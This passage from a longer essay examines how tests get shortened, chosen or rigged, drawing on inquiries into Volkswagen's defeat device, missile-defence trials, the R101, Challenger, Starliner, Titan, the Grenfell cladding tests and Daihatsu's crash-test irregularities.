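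In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable analysers to three diesel cars and drove them around California. They were working under a contract from the International Council on Clean Transportation, which hoped to show Europeans that diesels could be clean under stricter American rules. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, depending on the route, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, stayed at or below the limit on most routes, so ordinary driving alone did not explain the Volkswagens' high emissions. Both Volkswagens had passed when tested on rollers in a Californian state laboratory.

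The university's 2014 report did not identify the cause. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled nearly 500,000 cars for a software update. California's regulator then tested an updated car on the road and found that it still exceeded the limit. The regulator also devised a laboratory test that repeated one phase of the official test, and nitrogen oxide emissions rose during the run. Volkswagen had no good explanation. It admitted to the defeat device in September 2015, after the regulators refused to approve its diesel cars for the following year, and later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods using false statements.

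Temperature-dependent emission controls occupy a grey area between tyre choice and Volkswagen's test-detecting software. Many European diesels reduced their emission controls in cold or hot weather, which manufacturers said protected the engine. In one Volkswagen system, the controls worked fully only between 15 and 33 °C. The old European test cycle required a laboratory at 20 to 30 °C, so the controls worked fully during the test without the software having to recognise it, but were reduced for much of a German winter. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this system was a defeat device and that manufacturers could not justify such a device merely by pointing to wear on parts.

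### Taking the test onto the road

American regulators responded in September 2015 by telling manufacturers that they would add tests under other driving conditions, without saying which. The EU made a road test part of approval for new types of car from 2017 and for nearly all new cars from 2019. In this test, the car carries a portable analyser and is driven for about an hour and a half to two hours through town, country and motorway traffic.

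In 2014 the ICCT pooled road measurements of 15 modern diesels and found average nitrogen oxide emissions of about seven times the European limit, which showed the need for a road test. The first version of the test allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit, and later versions allowed about 1.5 times. These allowances were partly a margin for measurement error and partly a concession to carmakers. Even so, roadside sensors have since recorded much lower emissions from diesels that had to pass the road test than from those that didn't, so manufacturers evidently could reduce emissions when approval depended on it.

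The rules for the road test set limits on temperature, altitude and driving style, and a manufacturer can still design for conditions within them. But the test has no fixed sequence of speeds for software to recognise, and a tester can choose a route the manufacturer hasn't seen.

For CO2, the laboratory figure still counts towards a manufacturer's target. Officials check it by testing cars already in use, and must report any deviation or "artificial strategies" to the European Commission. Following such checks, the European Commission (2026) published a decision in August 2026 correcting the CO2 values of every car first registered in 2024 in one manufacturer's affected family. Because the correction covers the whole family, the manufacturer has less to gain from one well-prepared test car.

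### Missiles that nobody can borrow

Universities cannot buy an American missile interceptor and test it under conditions they choose. The Ground-based Midcourse Defense system has interceptors in Alaska and California that are meant to destroy long-range missiles in space by colliding with them. The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency develops the system and plans its tests. GAO and the Pentagon's operational test office review the results, but they depend on the trials the agency runs.

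GAO compared the Missile Defense Agency's test plans with its record in *Assessment of Testing Approach Needed as Delays and Changes Persist* (2020). Over the previous decade, the agency had carried out only 37% of its planned testing, across missile defence as a whole, in the year for which it was first scheduled. Many of the other tests took place later or in another form, but commanders received equipment before they had the evidence that the planned tests were meant to provide.

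The tests that did take place were easier than a war would be. In a test, the agency chooses the hour, the direction, the number of missiles and any decoys, and the crews know roughly when to expect the launch. An enemy would make these choices in a war, and might surround each warhead with decoys. In early intercept tests, the target carried a radar beacon because the agency had no suitable radar in the right place. The agency put its first interceptors on alert in 2004 but did not try one against a target of intercontinental range until 2017. For several years, the test office wrote in its annual reports that the system had only a limited ability to stop small numbers of simple missiles.

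Cost and range safety limit what the agency can test in flight. The 2017 test cost about $244 million. Putting the failure rate below 1% would take 300 trials without a failure, which would cost $73 billion at that price. Even then, the results wouldn't be useful for estimating performance against decoys that none of the trials included. The system has had only about twenty intercept attempts since 1999. The choice of test conditions is narrower still because debris has to fall into empty sea and the agency can't fly a target over a city. The agency relies on ground tests and simulations for much of the rest, but the test office has repeatedly found that some of the simulations lacked independent validation.

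Test targets can also fail. In May 2007 one fell short, so the agency launched no interceptor and called the event a "no test". It succeeded with a new target that September. Leaving the first attempt out of the interceptor's record was reasonable, since the interceptor was never tested. In December 2008 a target failed to release its decoys, but the interceptor hit it and the agency announced a success. Anyone who only counts successes will credit the system with passing a harder test than the one it faced.

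A shortfall in testing doesn't by itself show that the agency wanted to avoid failure. Late targets, busy ranges and unfinished hardware delay easy tests as well as hard ones, and GAO found that all three contributed to the shortfall. The interceptors have also missed in public, including twice in 2010 and again in 2013, and a little under half of all attempts have failed. An agency that ran only easy trials would have failed less often. But repeated, expensive public failures also give the agency a good reason to make the next trial easier.

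A total such as GAO's 37% can't distinguish between these explanations. An investigator would need to know which tests slipped, and whether those with decoys or several targets slipped more often than the simple ones. Even if they did, the reason could be innocent, because a complicated target takes longer to build. The agency's internal documents about each change would be better evidence.

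## Inquiries into tests cut short for a deadline or a demonstration

Official inquiries can summon witnesses and demand files, so they can often get internal documents that outsiders lack. The four cases in this section run from a British airship in 1930 to a submersible in 2023. In each, investigators could identify the missing test but had more trouble establishing why it was missing.

### A minister's airship

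The British government built the R101, a hydrogen airship, to carry passengers and mail to India. It first flew in 1929 but could lift far too little. In the summer of 1930 the Royal Airship Works at Cardington lengthened it to 777 feet to make room for another gasbag, which added 8.6 tons of lift, according to *Cause of the Loss of R.101* (1931). On the evening of 4 October it left for India with 54 people on board. Early the next morning it crashed near Beauvais in northern France and burned, killing 48 of them, including Lord Thomson, the Secretary of State for Air.

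The captain, Carmichael Irwin, had planned a 24-hour trial of the altered airship R.101, with long periods at high speed, followed by a full structural inspection before it flew again (Gratton, *Flight Testing the Titanic*, 2015). The trial began on 1 October and lasted 16 hours and 51 minutes. Nobody inspected the structure afterwards. The crew also couldn't make the full-speed run, because a faulty oil cooler had put one of the five engines out of action. According to *The R.101 story* (Davison, 2015), this trial was the only chance to make that run, because on earlier flights one engine had been permanently set in reverse to slow the ship at its mooring mast. The works fitted reversible engines only during the summer's alterations.

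According to *R101 Disaster*, a news agency report of the inquiry's hearings, Professor Leonard Bairstow reported on the day the trial began, without waiting for its results, that the lengthened ship met the airworthiness requirements. He relied on information from the works. The Director of Civil Aviation issued the certificate on 2 October and then left for India on the ship. Sir John Simon, who led the inquiry, asked whether the crew had dropped fuel or ballast during the trial, and whether the load had been similar to the one for India. He found it hard to believe that nobody had kept a record.

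Thomson had told his officials in writing that he "must insist" on the programme for India because he had made his plans accordingly. The prime ministers of the Empire were meeting in London that autumn, and he meant to fly to India and return before they dispersed. A speaker in the House of Lords said that Thomson had been anxious to demonstrate the future of airships to that conference (Hansard (1930)). Gratton notes that the works had already lost time by starting the alterations late, because the R101 had to appear at the Royal Air Force's display at Hendon.

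The minutes of one meeting, however, record Thomson telling Reginald Colmore, who ran the airship programme, not to let a minister's anxiety to leave sway his judgement. Sir John Higgins, Colmore's former superior at the Air Ministry, testified that anyone who thought the trial unsatisfactory would have told Thomson, according to *The R101's Trials*, another report from the hearings. But Gratton finds that officials softened their colleagues' warnings each time they passed them to a superior, so Thomson heard mild concern at most. Even if he sincerely invited objections, officials may have held back because they already knew his travel dates.

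Higgins's successor, Hugh Dowding, was on board for the trial. He denied cutting it short because of the rush, and said he had told Colmore to make the full-power run soon after leaving for India. Colmore was dead, but his widow wrote to Simon that the notes of the meeting recorded only a question or suggestion. Either way, the full-power run would have taken place with passengers on board. Britain's state-owned airline had stopped carrying passengers on test flights after four of its employees died on one in 1928.

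Simon and his two assessors concluded that gas had escaped from one or more of the forward gasbags, probably after the outer cover tore near the nose, and that the ship would not have set off that evening if reasons of public policy had not made leaving so desirable. According to Davison, the experts' best guess is that the tear was in a part of the upper cover that the works had not replaced that summer. A long run at full speed would have strained that part, and an inspection might have found damage there or in the gasbags, which were known to rub against the frame.

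The storm the R101 met over France was the worst weather a British rigid airship had ever met over land. Some suspected that the gas valves may have leaked when the ship rolled. The works' design office estimated that such leaks could have lost at most 7.9 tons of lift over the whole flight, but the National Physical Laboratory thought it would take a loss of 13 tons to cause the fatal dive by itself. Even Irwin's complete trial might not have exposed the leaks in calm weather. Thomas Cave-Browne-Cave, the officer responsible for the engines, later argued that the R101 could almost certainly have reached India if Colmore had been free to choose the day of departure. The inquiry therefore produced good evidence that a timetable shaped the testing, but weaker evidence that the dropped tests would have saved the ship.

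### Challenger and the missing cold

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people on board died. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of its two solid-fuel boosters. The seal failed in one joint of the right-hand booster, and hot gas escaped.

Morton Thiokol, which made Challenger's boosters, had fired several on the ground to qualify the design. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, led by William Rogers, found the test programme inadequate. NASA had not required the company to set up the test motors as they would be in flight, and the company fired them lying on their side. No one had fired a booster in severe cold. The coldest joint in a ground firing was at about 47°F (8°C), and the coldest in a launch was at 53°F (12°C). Engineers expected about 29°F (−2°C) on the morning of Challenger's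 launch.

A booster joint has to seal in a fraction of a second, and one laboratory test had suggested that cold O-rings might respond too slowly. Thiokol's engineers had squeezed pieces of O-ring between metal plates, moved the plates slightly apart and timed how long the rubber took to follow. At 100°F it never lost contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not recovered when they ended the test after ten minutes.

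On the evening before Challenger's launch, the engineers recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F. Managers at NASA's Marshall centre, which was responsible for the boosters, objected that temperature did not seem to determine O-ring damage, since the coldest flight had the worst damage but a flight at 75°F had also been damaged. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* shows the flaw in this comparison with two plots. The upper plot includes only the flights with heat damage to the O-rings, which are scattered between 53°F and 75°F in no obvious pattern. The lower plot adds the flights without damage, all of which were at 66°F or above.

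All four launches with a joint colder than 65°F had damage, compared with three of the roughly twenty warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been less than 1 in 250. Anyone at the meeting could have calculated this by hand from records that NASA and Thiokol already had.

The people presenting the data wanted to stop the launch, and leaving out the undamaged flights weakened their case, so the omission does not look like selective disclosure. Engineers who investigate damage collect cases of damage, and it seems that no one that evening realized the undamaged flights were evidence too.

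The managers also reversed the burden of proof. In an ordinary prelaunch review, a contractor had to show that its part was ready to fly. Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, and Roger Boisjoly, its seal specialist, both testified that this time they felt they had to prove the booster would fail. They couldn't, because nobody had fired a booster at 29°F. The lack of a cold test would normally have been a reason to wait, but it became a reason to launch. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, talked among themselves for about half an hour and then recommended launching, although they had no new measurements.

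The launch had slipped several times, and NASA had promised Congress and its customers many more flights a year than it was achieving. Public interest was unusually high because one of the crew, Christa McAuliffe, was a schoolteacher who was to give lessons from orbit. Everyone with a key part in the decision denied under oath that any outside pressure had reached them, despite rumours that the White House had wanted the shuttle up in time for a presidential speech. The commissioners did conclude that Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers to accommodate a major customer.

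There is clearer evidence of what a cold test of Challenger's O-rings might have shown than of what further trials of the R101 might have. At a televised hearing, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, squeezed a piece of O-ring in a clamp, dropped it in iced water and showed that it was slow to spring back. He later admitted that he had tried this privately that morning to make sure it would work, so at the hearing he was demonstrating a result he already knew. The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials with the final say would have launched if they had known all the facts. Those officials had not heard about the engineers' written recommendation against launching or their continuing opposition.

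### Pressure or habit

Investigators and historians still disagree about what kind of failure the Challenger accident was. The Rogers Commission held that managers at NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the problem with the joint, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk, while NASA played it down in briefings. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, summarises the commission as charging the managers with failing to prevent a predictable accident. On this account, they knew or should have known enough to prevent it, but gave way to the schedule.

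The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the same archive for years and reached a different conclusion in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that managers had mostly followed the rules, though she had expected to find them breaking rules to meet a date. Engineers first saw a scorched O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They analysed it, worked out that the seal still had a margin, and recorded the risk as acceptable. When similar damage appeared on a later flight, they no longer treated it as a warning because they had seen it before. Each step was small and went through the proper reviews, and some of the engineers who opposed the launch in 1986 had signed off on earlier flights. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, schedule pressure also played a part, but it was so familiar that people no longer noticed themselves responding to it.

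Vaughan's account explains the years before 1986 much better than a story of managers yielding to pressure does, because pressure on one evening can't explain why NASA had been flying a damaged joint since 1981. It explains the evening itself less well. Boisjoly had warned in a memo six months earlier that the joint could cause a catastrophe, so the danger had not become normal to him. The recommendation was also reversed in a half-hour meeting at which a senior manager told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Vaughan replies that the engineers' argument was weak by NASA's own standards, which required numbers, and that their charts contradicted what they had said before earlier flights. That is true, but the same standards had not required anyone to justify launching at 29°F with numbers.

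Selective testing is harder to identify if Vaughan's version is right. If engineers gradually stop seeing a need for a test, nobody decides against it because of the result it might give, so there will be no incriminating email to find.

### Starliner in pieces

Boeing built the Starliner capsule under a NASA contract to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. It first flew to orbit in December 2019, without a crew. Its clock was wrong by about eleven hours because it had taken the time from the rocket too early, so after separation the capsule behaved as though it were in another part of the mission. It burned too much propellant to reach the station and landed two days later. While it was still in orbit, engineers looking for other faults found one that could have made the discarded service module bump into the crew capsule before re-entry, and they corrected it with hours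 to spare.

Boeing had tested the software thoroughly, but in segments. One test covered the launch and stopped when the capsule separated from the rocket, just before the wrong clock setting would have had any effect. Later tests started with the clock already set correctly. A single run from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours. Boeing's programme manager, John Mulholland, said in February 2020 that the team had thought it more sensible to divide the mission into pieces and test each piece many times, and denied that Boeing had been trying to save money.

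There was pressure to fly soon, because Boeing was years late and competing with SpaceX, and NASA was buying seats for its astronauts from Russia. But the joint review by NASA and Boeing published no evidence that anyone had cancelled a full test run to meet a deadline. The choice to test in segments looks more like the risk-based planning that every tester has to do, with the handovers between segments overlooked. The review made 80 recommendations, 21 of them about testing and simulation, and called for a complete run on as much real hardware as possible before every flight. NASA also accepted that its oversight of the software had been too light.

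It is clearer in this case than in the other three that the missing test would have found the fault. The clock error would have appeared every time anyone ran the software past separation, whereas the effect of rough air on an airship's cover depends partly on chance.

In June 2024 Starliner took two astronauts to the station for a planned stay of about a week. Five of its 28 small manoeuvring thrusters cut out during the approach, and helium leaked from the propulsion system. NASA brought the capsule back empty, and the astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule after nine months. NASA published its investigation in February 2026 and put the flight in its most serious class of mishap, although nobody was hurt. The investigators blamed hardware failures, gaps in the qualification of parts, poor leadership and a breakdown in working culture.

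Thrusters had failed on both earlier uncrewed flights, and the engineers had dealt with the failures without finding the root cause. That resembles the scorched O-rings more than the software error of 2019. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, acknowledged that the agency's wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering and operational decisions, especially during the crewed flight and straight after it. So NASA, which as the customer was supposed to be sceptical of Boeing's evidence, had its own reasons to want Starliner to pass.

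### Titan and its paying crew

OceanGate took customers to the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,800 metres down, in Titan, a submersible with a carbon-fibre and titanium hull. On 18 June 2023 the hull imploded on the way down, killing all five people aboard, including Stockton Rush, who ran the company and was piloting. The US Coast Guard and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) each published a report in 2025.

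Passenger submersibles normally go through classification, in which an independent society reviews the design, watches the construction, witnesses pressure tests and then inspects the vessel regularly. OceanGate refused classification. In 2018 more than thirty people from the industry signed a letter urging its chief executive, Stockton Rush, to reconsider. The company replied publicly the following year that classification societies were slow to deal with new designs and that operators' mistakes cause most accidents. The first point had some merit, since no society had ready-made rules for a carbon-fibre hull at the depth OceanGate planned to reach, but a design without established rules needs more testing than a conventional one.

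OceanGate's first full-size hull developed a crack after a series of dives in 2018 and 2019, and the company scrapped it. OceanGate tested the second hull in a pressure chamber in 2021 and began using it to carry customers to the wreck of the Titanic that summer. The company never put a hull of the final design through many pressure cycles, or loaded one until it broke, to measure its strength and lifespan. The NTSB's investigators concluded that OceanGate did not know either.

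Instead of such tests, Rush relied on sensors that recorded sounds from the hull and measured its strain during each dive. In July 2022, as Titan came up from its 80th dive, the people on board heard a loud bang. The strain readings changed on the dives that followed. According to the NTSB, layers of the carbon fibre had separated, and a correct analysis of its own data would have led the company to take Titan out of service then. Rush attributed the noise to the hull shifting in its frame. Titan made further dives that season, and the company then stored it outdoors in Newfoundland for the winter, a decision the Coast Guard linked to the company's shortage of money.

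The pressure to dive in Titan came from customers, who paid as much as $250,000 each, and from Rush himself, rather than from a minister or space agency. OceanGate first advertised dives to the Titanic for 2018, then postponed them year after year. It called its passengers "mission specialists" and gave them small tasks, a practice the Coast Guard's investigators regarded as a way around the rules for passenger vessels. Television crews also came along. Each time Titan returned, the dive therefore served as a demonstration that helped OceanGate sell the next one.

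The same record was very weak evidence that the hull was safe. The second hull had reached the wreck about 13 times by the end of 2022. Even if each dive were an independent trial, 13 without an implosion would rule out only failure rates above roughly 21% per dive. The dives weren't independent, because each one could weaken the hull for the next. A customer in 2023 may have found the 13 safe returns reassuring, but each of those dives had added wear to the hull.

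The missing tests would have used up at least one more hull. A careful inspection after the bang would have been far cheaper and had a good chance of finding the damage, though carbon fibre that thick is hard to scan. David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, had asked for such a scan of the first hull. He set out his concerns in a report in 2018, and Rush fired him. Lochridge complained to the federal workplace safety agency, and the Coast Guard's investigators thought that a prompt response from the agency might have led the government to intervene years before the accident. They also said that the threat of being fired kept people at the firm from raising safety concerns. Of the four cases, this one comes closest to proving that someone avoided a test because of what it might show, though Rush may well have believed in his hull, since he kept diving in it.

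### Accidents that never happened

The investigators in all four cases knew the outcome. In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who learn the outcome of an event think that outcome was more predictable than other people do, and don't notice the effect on themselves. An investigator who reads Boisjoly's memo after the explosion can hardly weigh it as his managers did, among dozens of other memos about parts that never failed. Hindsight is a reason to be cautious about the commission's view that officials who knew all the facts would not have launched. It is less of a problem for claims about what the testers did, such as that the R101's trial ended after 16 hours and 51 minutes.

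The people who conduct inquiries have loyalties too. Davison quotes a private list of what was to blame, in which John Moore-Brabazon, one of Simon's assessors, put the "subordination of technical problems to political pressure" first. Yet the public report he helped produce was so tactful that he later congratulated Simon on having "offended nobody". Most of the people who had made the decisions were dead, and their colleagues did not want to damage their reputations. Peter Masefield reported that the aerodynamicist Roderick Collar believed Simon had ruled out any criticism of the crew. In a case like this, the published findings probably understate the pressure.

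A larger problem, which better investigators can't fix, is that inquiries mostly examine projects that ended in disaster. If nine in ten large projects dropped a planned test before they started operating, inquiries would find a dropped test in about nine in ten disasters, even if dropping tests never did any harm. To learn whether it does harm, somebody would have to look at the projects that dropped tests and were fine. Almost nobody does, and the experiments on near misses found that people tend to remember a lucky escape as a success. The major inquiries into the 737 MAX also began only after it had crashed.

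Some projects that took such risks succeeded. In 1968 NASA sent three astronauts around the Moon on only the third flight of its Saturn V rocket. On the second flight, two engines had shut down early and another had failed to restart in orbit. NASA had planned a more cautious sequence of flights, and it faced a presidential deadline and competition from the Soviet Union. Apollo 8 came home safely, and people remember the decision as bold. The R101's sister ship, the R100, flew to Montreal and back in the summer of 1930, a trip that Davison calls "risky but commendable". If either craft had crashed, an inquiry would easily have found the warnings.

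A collection of inquiries therefore leaves out the uneventful cases, as the upper of the two Challenger plots leaves out the uneventful flights. Routine audits are one way to find those cases, because auditors choose programmes without waiting for them to fail. GAO's audit of missile defence suggests that late and missing tests are common in some fields, and so that a missing test alone is a poor predictor of disaster. The inquiries are better evidence for the narrower claim that people who knew a test was missing found reasons to go ahead when a date or an audience mattered, and the files contain what those people said at the time.

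## Inquiries into tests chosen to win a certificate

The official who certified the R101 was helping an airship to leave on time. Many manufacturers can't sell a product without a certificate, because the law or their customers require one. That gives them a reason to choose whichever test they are most likely to pass. Inquiries into a fire in London, a Japanese carmaker and an American airliner each found that firms had shaped the evidence behind a certificate, though not always knowingly.

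### Setting fire to a wall

On 14 June 2017, a kitchen fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, spread to the outside walls and killed 72 people. During a recent refurbishment, contractors had covered the concrete with boards of plastic foam insulation and hung thin panels in front of them to keep out the rain. Each panel had a core of polyethylene, a flammable plastic, between two sheets of aluminium. A public inquiry found that the panels were the main reason the fire spread so fast and that the foam contributed.

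The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) examines how three firms tested and sold materials used on the tower. Arconic made the panels, Celotex made most of the foam, and Kingspan made about 5% of it.

Government guidance said insulation on buildings taller than 18 metres should be of "limited combustibility", a standard that plastic foam can't meet. But the guidance also accepted a combustible material if the complete wall containing it had passed a large-scale fire test called BS 8414, which the trade magazine Inside Housing describes as a back door.

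For this test, builders put up a section of wall at least eight metres high, with the same frame, insulation and panels as the planned building. They also fit fire barriers, strips that block the gap behind the panels. Technicians then burn a large stack of timber in an opening at the bottom to simulate a fire bursting out of a window. The wall fails if sensors five metres above the opening get hotter than about 600°C too soon, and the technicians stop the test if flames rise above the top of the wall.

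The result depends on how the parts work together. If a panel melts or cracks, the fire enters the gap behind it and can climb past the barriers. A tough outer board can keep fire away from foam that would otherwise burn fiercely. A pass is therefore evidence about one combination of materials, and the official classification covers only that combination.

### Celotex's second attempt

Celotex estimated that it had missed sales of 70,000 square metres of insulation between August 2012 and January 2013 because it had no product suitable for tall buildings. It gave the problem to Jonathan Roper, a business graduate who had joined straight from university. In November 2013 he showed his managers slides with estimates of the insulation's chance of passing the fire test behind different outer panels. The estimate was less than 50% with panels like Grenfell's and improved fire barriers, 80% with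 a more fire-resistant panel, and 90% with a cement board that builders seldom used as cladding.

Days earlier, Roper had written to his manager that "realistically our product shouldn't be used behind most cladding panels" because it would burn. One option on his slides was to test a typical wall and tell customers that the result applied only to that wall. Roper thought this would mean re-educating the whole market, because Kingspan was already selling its foam for tall buildings on the strength of a single test. At this stage the managers turned down the easiest test and chose the panel with the 80% chance of passing.

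The wall failed in February 2014, when flames went over the top after 26 minutes. It passed in May, after Celotex added two sets of fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards. The Independent quotes the inquiry's finding that Celotex put them "in critical positions to ensure that it passed". According to Inside Housing, some were 6 millimetres thick and sat between the temperature sensors, where they could hold back the fire near the points used to judge the result.

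The test report and Celotex's advertising both left out the boards. A builder who followed the report exactly would have built a weaker wall than the one that passed.

The Building Research Establishment (BRE) both ran the test and wrote the report. At the hearings, lawyers pressed BRE's Philip Clark on whether he had known about the boards. According to Inside Housing, he replied that a client who went out of their way to deceive might have managed it. The inquiry nevertheless found BRE complicit. It already doubted Clark's memory of the first test, because he denied commenting on how the wall had performed, although his head-mounted camera had recorded him saying he had "seen worse".

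Celotex says that it discovered the difference between the tested wall and the published description in a review after the fire, that its current management hadn't known, and that it disclosed the facts promptly. It withdrew the test in January 2018.

The inquiry also found an older practice at Celotex that was unrelated to fire. Since at least 2009, the company had measured several times a day how well its boards conducted heat and used only the most favourable reading, which is best-of-N selection. According to an internal memo, the process had to keep an auditor from finding out that staff were selecting results.

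### Eight fires at Kingspan

Kingspan's foam, called K15, passed the wall test in May 2005 behind cement boards that nobody would fit to a real building. The company chose the boards to represent any non-combustible panel, hoping that BRE would write a report extending the result to all such panels, but BRE did not. In 2006 Kingspan changed the recipe and began using foil facings with tiny holes, although the foil's manufacturer had warned that burning gases could escape through them.

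| Date of test | Foam in the wall | Outer panels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2005 | Old recipe | Cement board | Pass |
| December 2007 | New recipe | Aluminium | Fail |
| 9 April 2008 | New recipe | Rendered board | Fail |
| 24 April 2008 | New recipe | Aluminium | Fail |
| June 2008 | New recipe | Rendered board | Fail |
| January 2014 | Unknown version | Laminate | Fail |
| March 2014 | Trial version | Laminate | Fail |
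| July 2014 | Trial version | Terracotta tiles | Pass |

Neither pass involved the foam that Kingspan was selling after it changed the recipe, but the company advertised both and did not withdraw them until October 2020. Ivor Meredith, who arranged the 2005 and 2014 tests for Kingspan, described the December 2007 test as a "raging inferno" and told his managers that the new foam behaved very differently from the old, but they kept selling it. Before the July 2014 test, Meredith took steps to have the "trial" labels removed from the boards, and he later accepted that this might have been to keep BRE from noticing.

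Kingspan's technical director, Dr Rochefort, and its technical manager, Philip Heath, pointed out that the test covers a whole wall, so another part might have caused the failures. This is correct, but it applies equally to the passes. The cement board may explain the pass in 2005, just as the aluminium may explain failure in 2007. Rochefort also said he hadn't expected much difference because the two recipes were chemically so similar. That could explain why Kingspan launched the new foam without a full set of fire tests, but not why it relied on the old result after four failures.

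To get a separate rating for how flames spread across a surface, Kingspan tested the foil glued to a non-combustible backing, without any foam. It argued that the guidance referred only to the surface of a product. One of its employees called this "a bit of a cheat".

The inquiry found persistent dishonesty. Its best witness was Meredith, who admitted that Kingspan had pressed for favourable wording whether or not it was true. The Attorney General had promised that prosecutors would not use witnesses' evidence against them, which probably made it easier to be candid. Several of Meredith's former colleagues still denied knowing how Kingspan was using the July 2014 test, but emails and minutes contradicted them.

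### The folded panel

Arconic sold its panels as flat sheets. Specialist firms either riveted them to a frame or folded them into shallow trays, called cassettes, and hung these on hidden rails. In December 2004 CSTB, a French laboratory, tested both forms with a gas burner and measured the heat they gave off. The riveted panels earned a B on a scale from A1 (best) to F (worst). The cassettes burned so fiercely that the laboratory stopped the test after 850 seconds.

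Arconic's staff treated the second result as a fluke. They had expected cassettes to do better, because fewer edges of the plastic are exposed. But fabricators have to cut grooves in the aluminium to fold a panel into a cassette. The grooves expose more plastic, and the cassette can collect the plastic as it melts. Another test would have helped to show whether the result was a fluke, but Arconic didn't run one for more than six years. When it tested cassettes again, in 2011 and 2013, the laboratory had to stop both tests early too.

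Even the B rating for riveted panels was doubtful. Arconic's technical manager, Claude Wehrle, wrote to colleagues in 2016 that the company had got it by "arranging" the system to pass. The inquiry could not establish what he meant, but the first test left a gap of at least 50 millimetres behind the panel, compared with a more realistic 20 millimetres in later tests. In 2013, riveted panels earned only a C.

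To sell the panels for British housing, Arconic needed a certificate from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a commercial body that designers trusted. Arconic gave the BBA the riveted result and withheld the cassette result. The certificate, issued in January 2008, covered both forms without distinguishing between them. In 2010 Wehrle told colleagues that the cassettes' failure to reach grade B must stay "VERY CONFIDENTIAL". Housing Today's *Arconic, Celotex and Kingspan slammed for ‘systematic dishonesty’ by inquiry report* notes that the inquiry called the company's silence a deliberate strategy. In April 2014 Arconic's British sales representative sent the certificate to the firm installing Grenfell's cladding, two months after Wehrle had told the sales staff that both forms were now grade E.

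Arconic argued that the failed test involved a single specimen and produced no valid grade, that the BBA could have asked for more, and that designers were responsible for choosing suitable materials. The inquiry answered that the contract obliged Arconic to hand over all its test data, and that designers could not account for a result they had never seen. Arconic also said that the certificate recorded only what the panels could achieve in some arrangement. On that reading, any certificate would report the best result from an unknown number of tests.

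Wehrle and two colleagues refused to testify, citing a French law that restricts giving evidence to foreign proceedings. The inquiry therefore had to interpret Wehrle's emails without his explanation, although it thought they were clear enough. Wehrle had hidden the bad result, but he was also one of the few people at Arconic who pressed the company to act on the danger. In emails from 2015 and 2016, he urged it to stop selling the plastic-cored panels for buildings.

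### Certificates that the applicant helped to write

The BBA could not have known about the failed cassette test, but it had enough information to see that the evidence was incomplete, because the grade for the riveted panels applied only to that form, according to the test report. The BBA still agreed to assess the flat sheet as it left the factory, though nobody would use it that way. Nobody working on the certificate was an expert in how materials react to fire. Between October 2013 and January 2015, the BBA wrote to Arconic at least twelve times to ask whether anything had changed, and then completed its review without a proper answer.

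Kingspan had even more influence over its own certificate. The BBA copied Kingspan's passage about the 2005 test into the certificate word for word, not knowing that the recipe had changed. The certificate also told anyone planning a building taller than 18 metres to seek advice from the certificate holder, which meant Kingspan rather than an independent adviser.

In 2009 LABC, an organisation of council building inspectors, certified that K15 could count as a material of limited combustibility. LABC had received no test data to support the claim, and anyone who knew that K15 was plastic foam could have seen the mistake. Heath stopped further wall tests and decided to rely on the certificate "until we are challenged". In later emails, LABC officials worried about losing Kingspan's business. Gujarat's auditors similarly depended on the plants that paid them.

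Wintech, an outside façade consultancy, saw the problem without any confidential data. In 2006 it began asking how a test on a masonry wall could support the use of K15 on steel frames, and in October 2013 it threatened to go public unless Kingspan produced a relevant test within six months. NHBC, the largest private building inspector, set its own deadline in June 2014. These demands were reasonable, but Kingspan met them with the July 2014 pass, which it had obtained with a foam it never sold. Wintech and NHBC had asked only for a successful test, and they also needed proof that the sample matched the product.

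### Daihatsu's single attempt

Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary that makes small cars, admitted in April 2023 that it had rigged side-collision tests, after a whistleblower came forward. It had sold 88,000 cars of the affected models. Engineers had cut a notch in the door lining of the test cars so that it would break safely when the airbag opened. The cars on sale had no notch. In May the company also admitted submitting results from one side of a hybrid model as if they came from the other.

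An independent committee then found 174 new irregularities in 25 categories of test, according to Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023). They affected three engines and 64 models, including cars that Daihatsu built for other brands. Fortune (2023) reported that the oldest case dated from 1989 and that cases became more frequent from 2014.

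The committee sorted the 174 cases by method. Staff had made false statements in test documents in 143 cases, improperly altered or adjusted the test vehicle in 28, and manipulated the original data in three. Some test cars, for instance, used a timer to set off the airbag instead of the crash sensor used in customers' cars. A timer can fire the airbag at the right moment, so the test did not establish whether the sensor would do so.

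The committee blamed an extremely tight development schedule. Daihatsu had developed a successful small car unusually quickly in 2011, and managers came to expect the same speed from every project. They fixed the launch date early and kept the number of expensive prototypes low. The official crash test came near the end of development, and engineers felt they had one chance to pass it. The committee's chair, Makoto Kaiami, said that staff under this pressure "couldn’t report issues further up the chain of command", according to CarSifu's *Toyota vows reform after affiliate Daihatsu caught in safety scandal*. The committee found no evidence that senior managers had ordered the cheating, but held them responsible for the conditions that led to it.

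A rule that allows only one attempt should make a pass more informative, because retries raise the chance of passing by luck. At Daihatsu, the rule also made the consequences of failure so serious that engineers rigged the result beforehand. A cheaper, earlier test that they could fail without those consequences would have reduced the temptation to cheat. They might also have learned from it that they had no need to.

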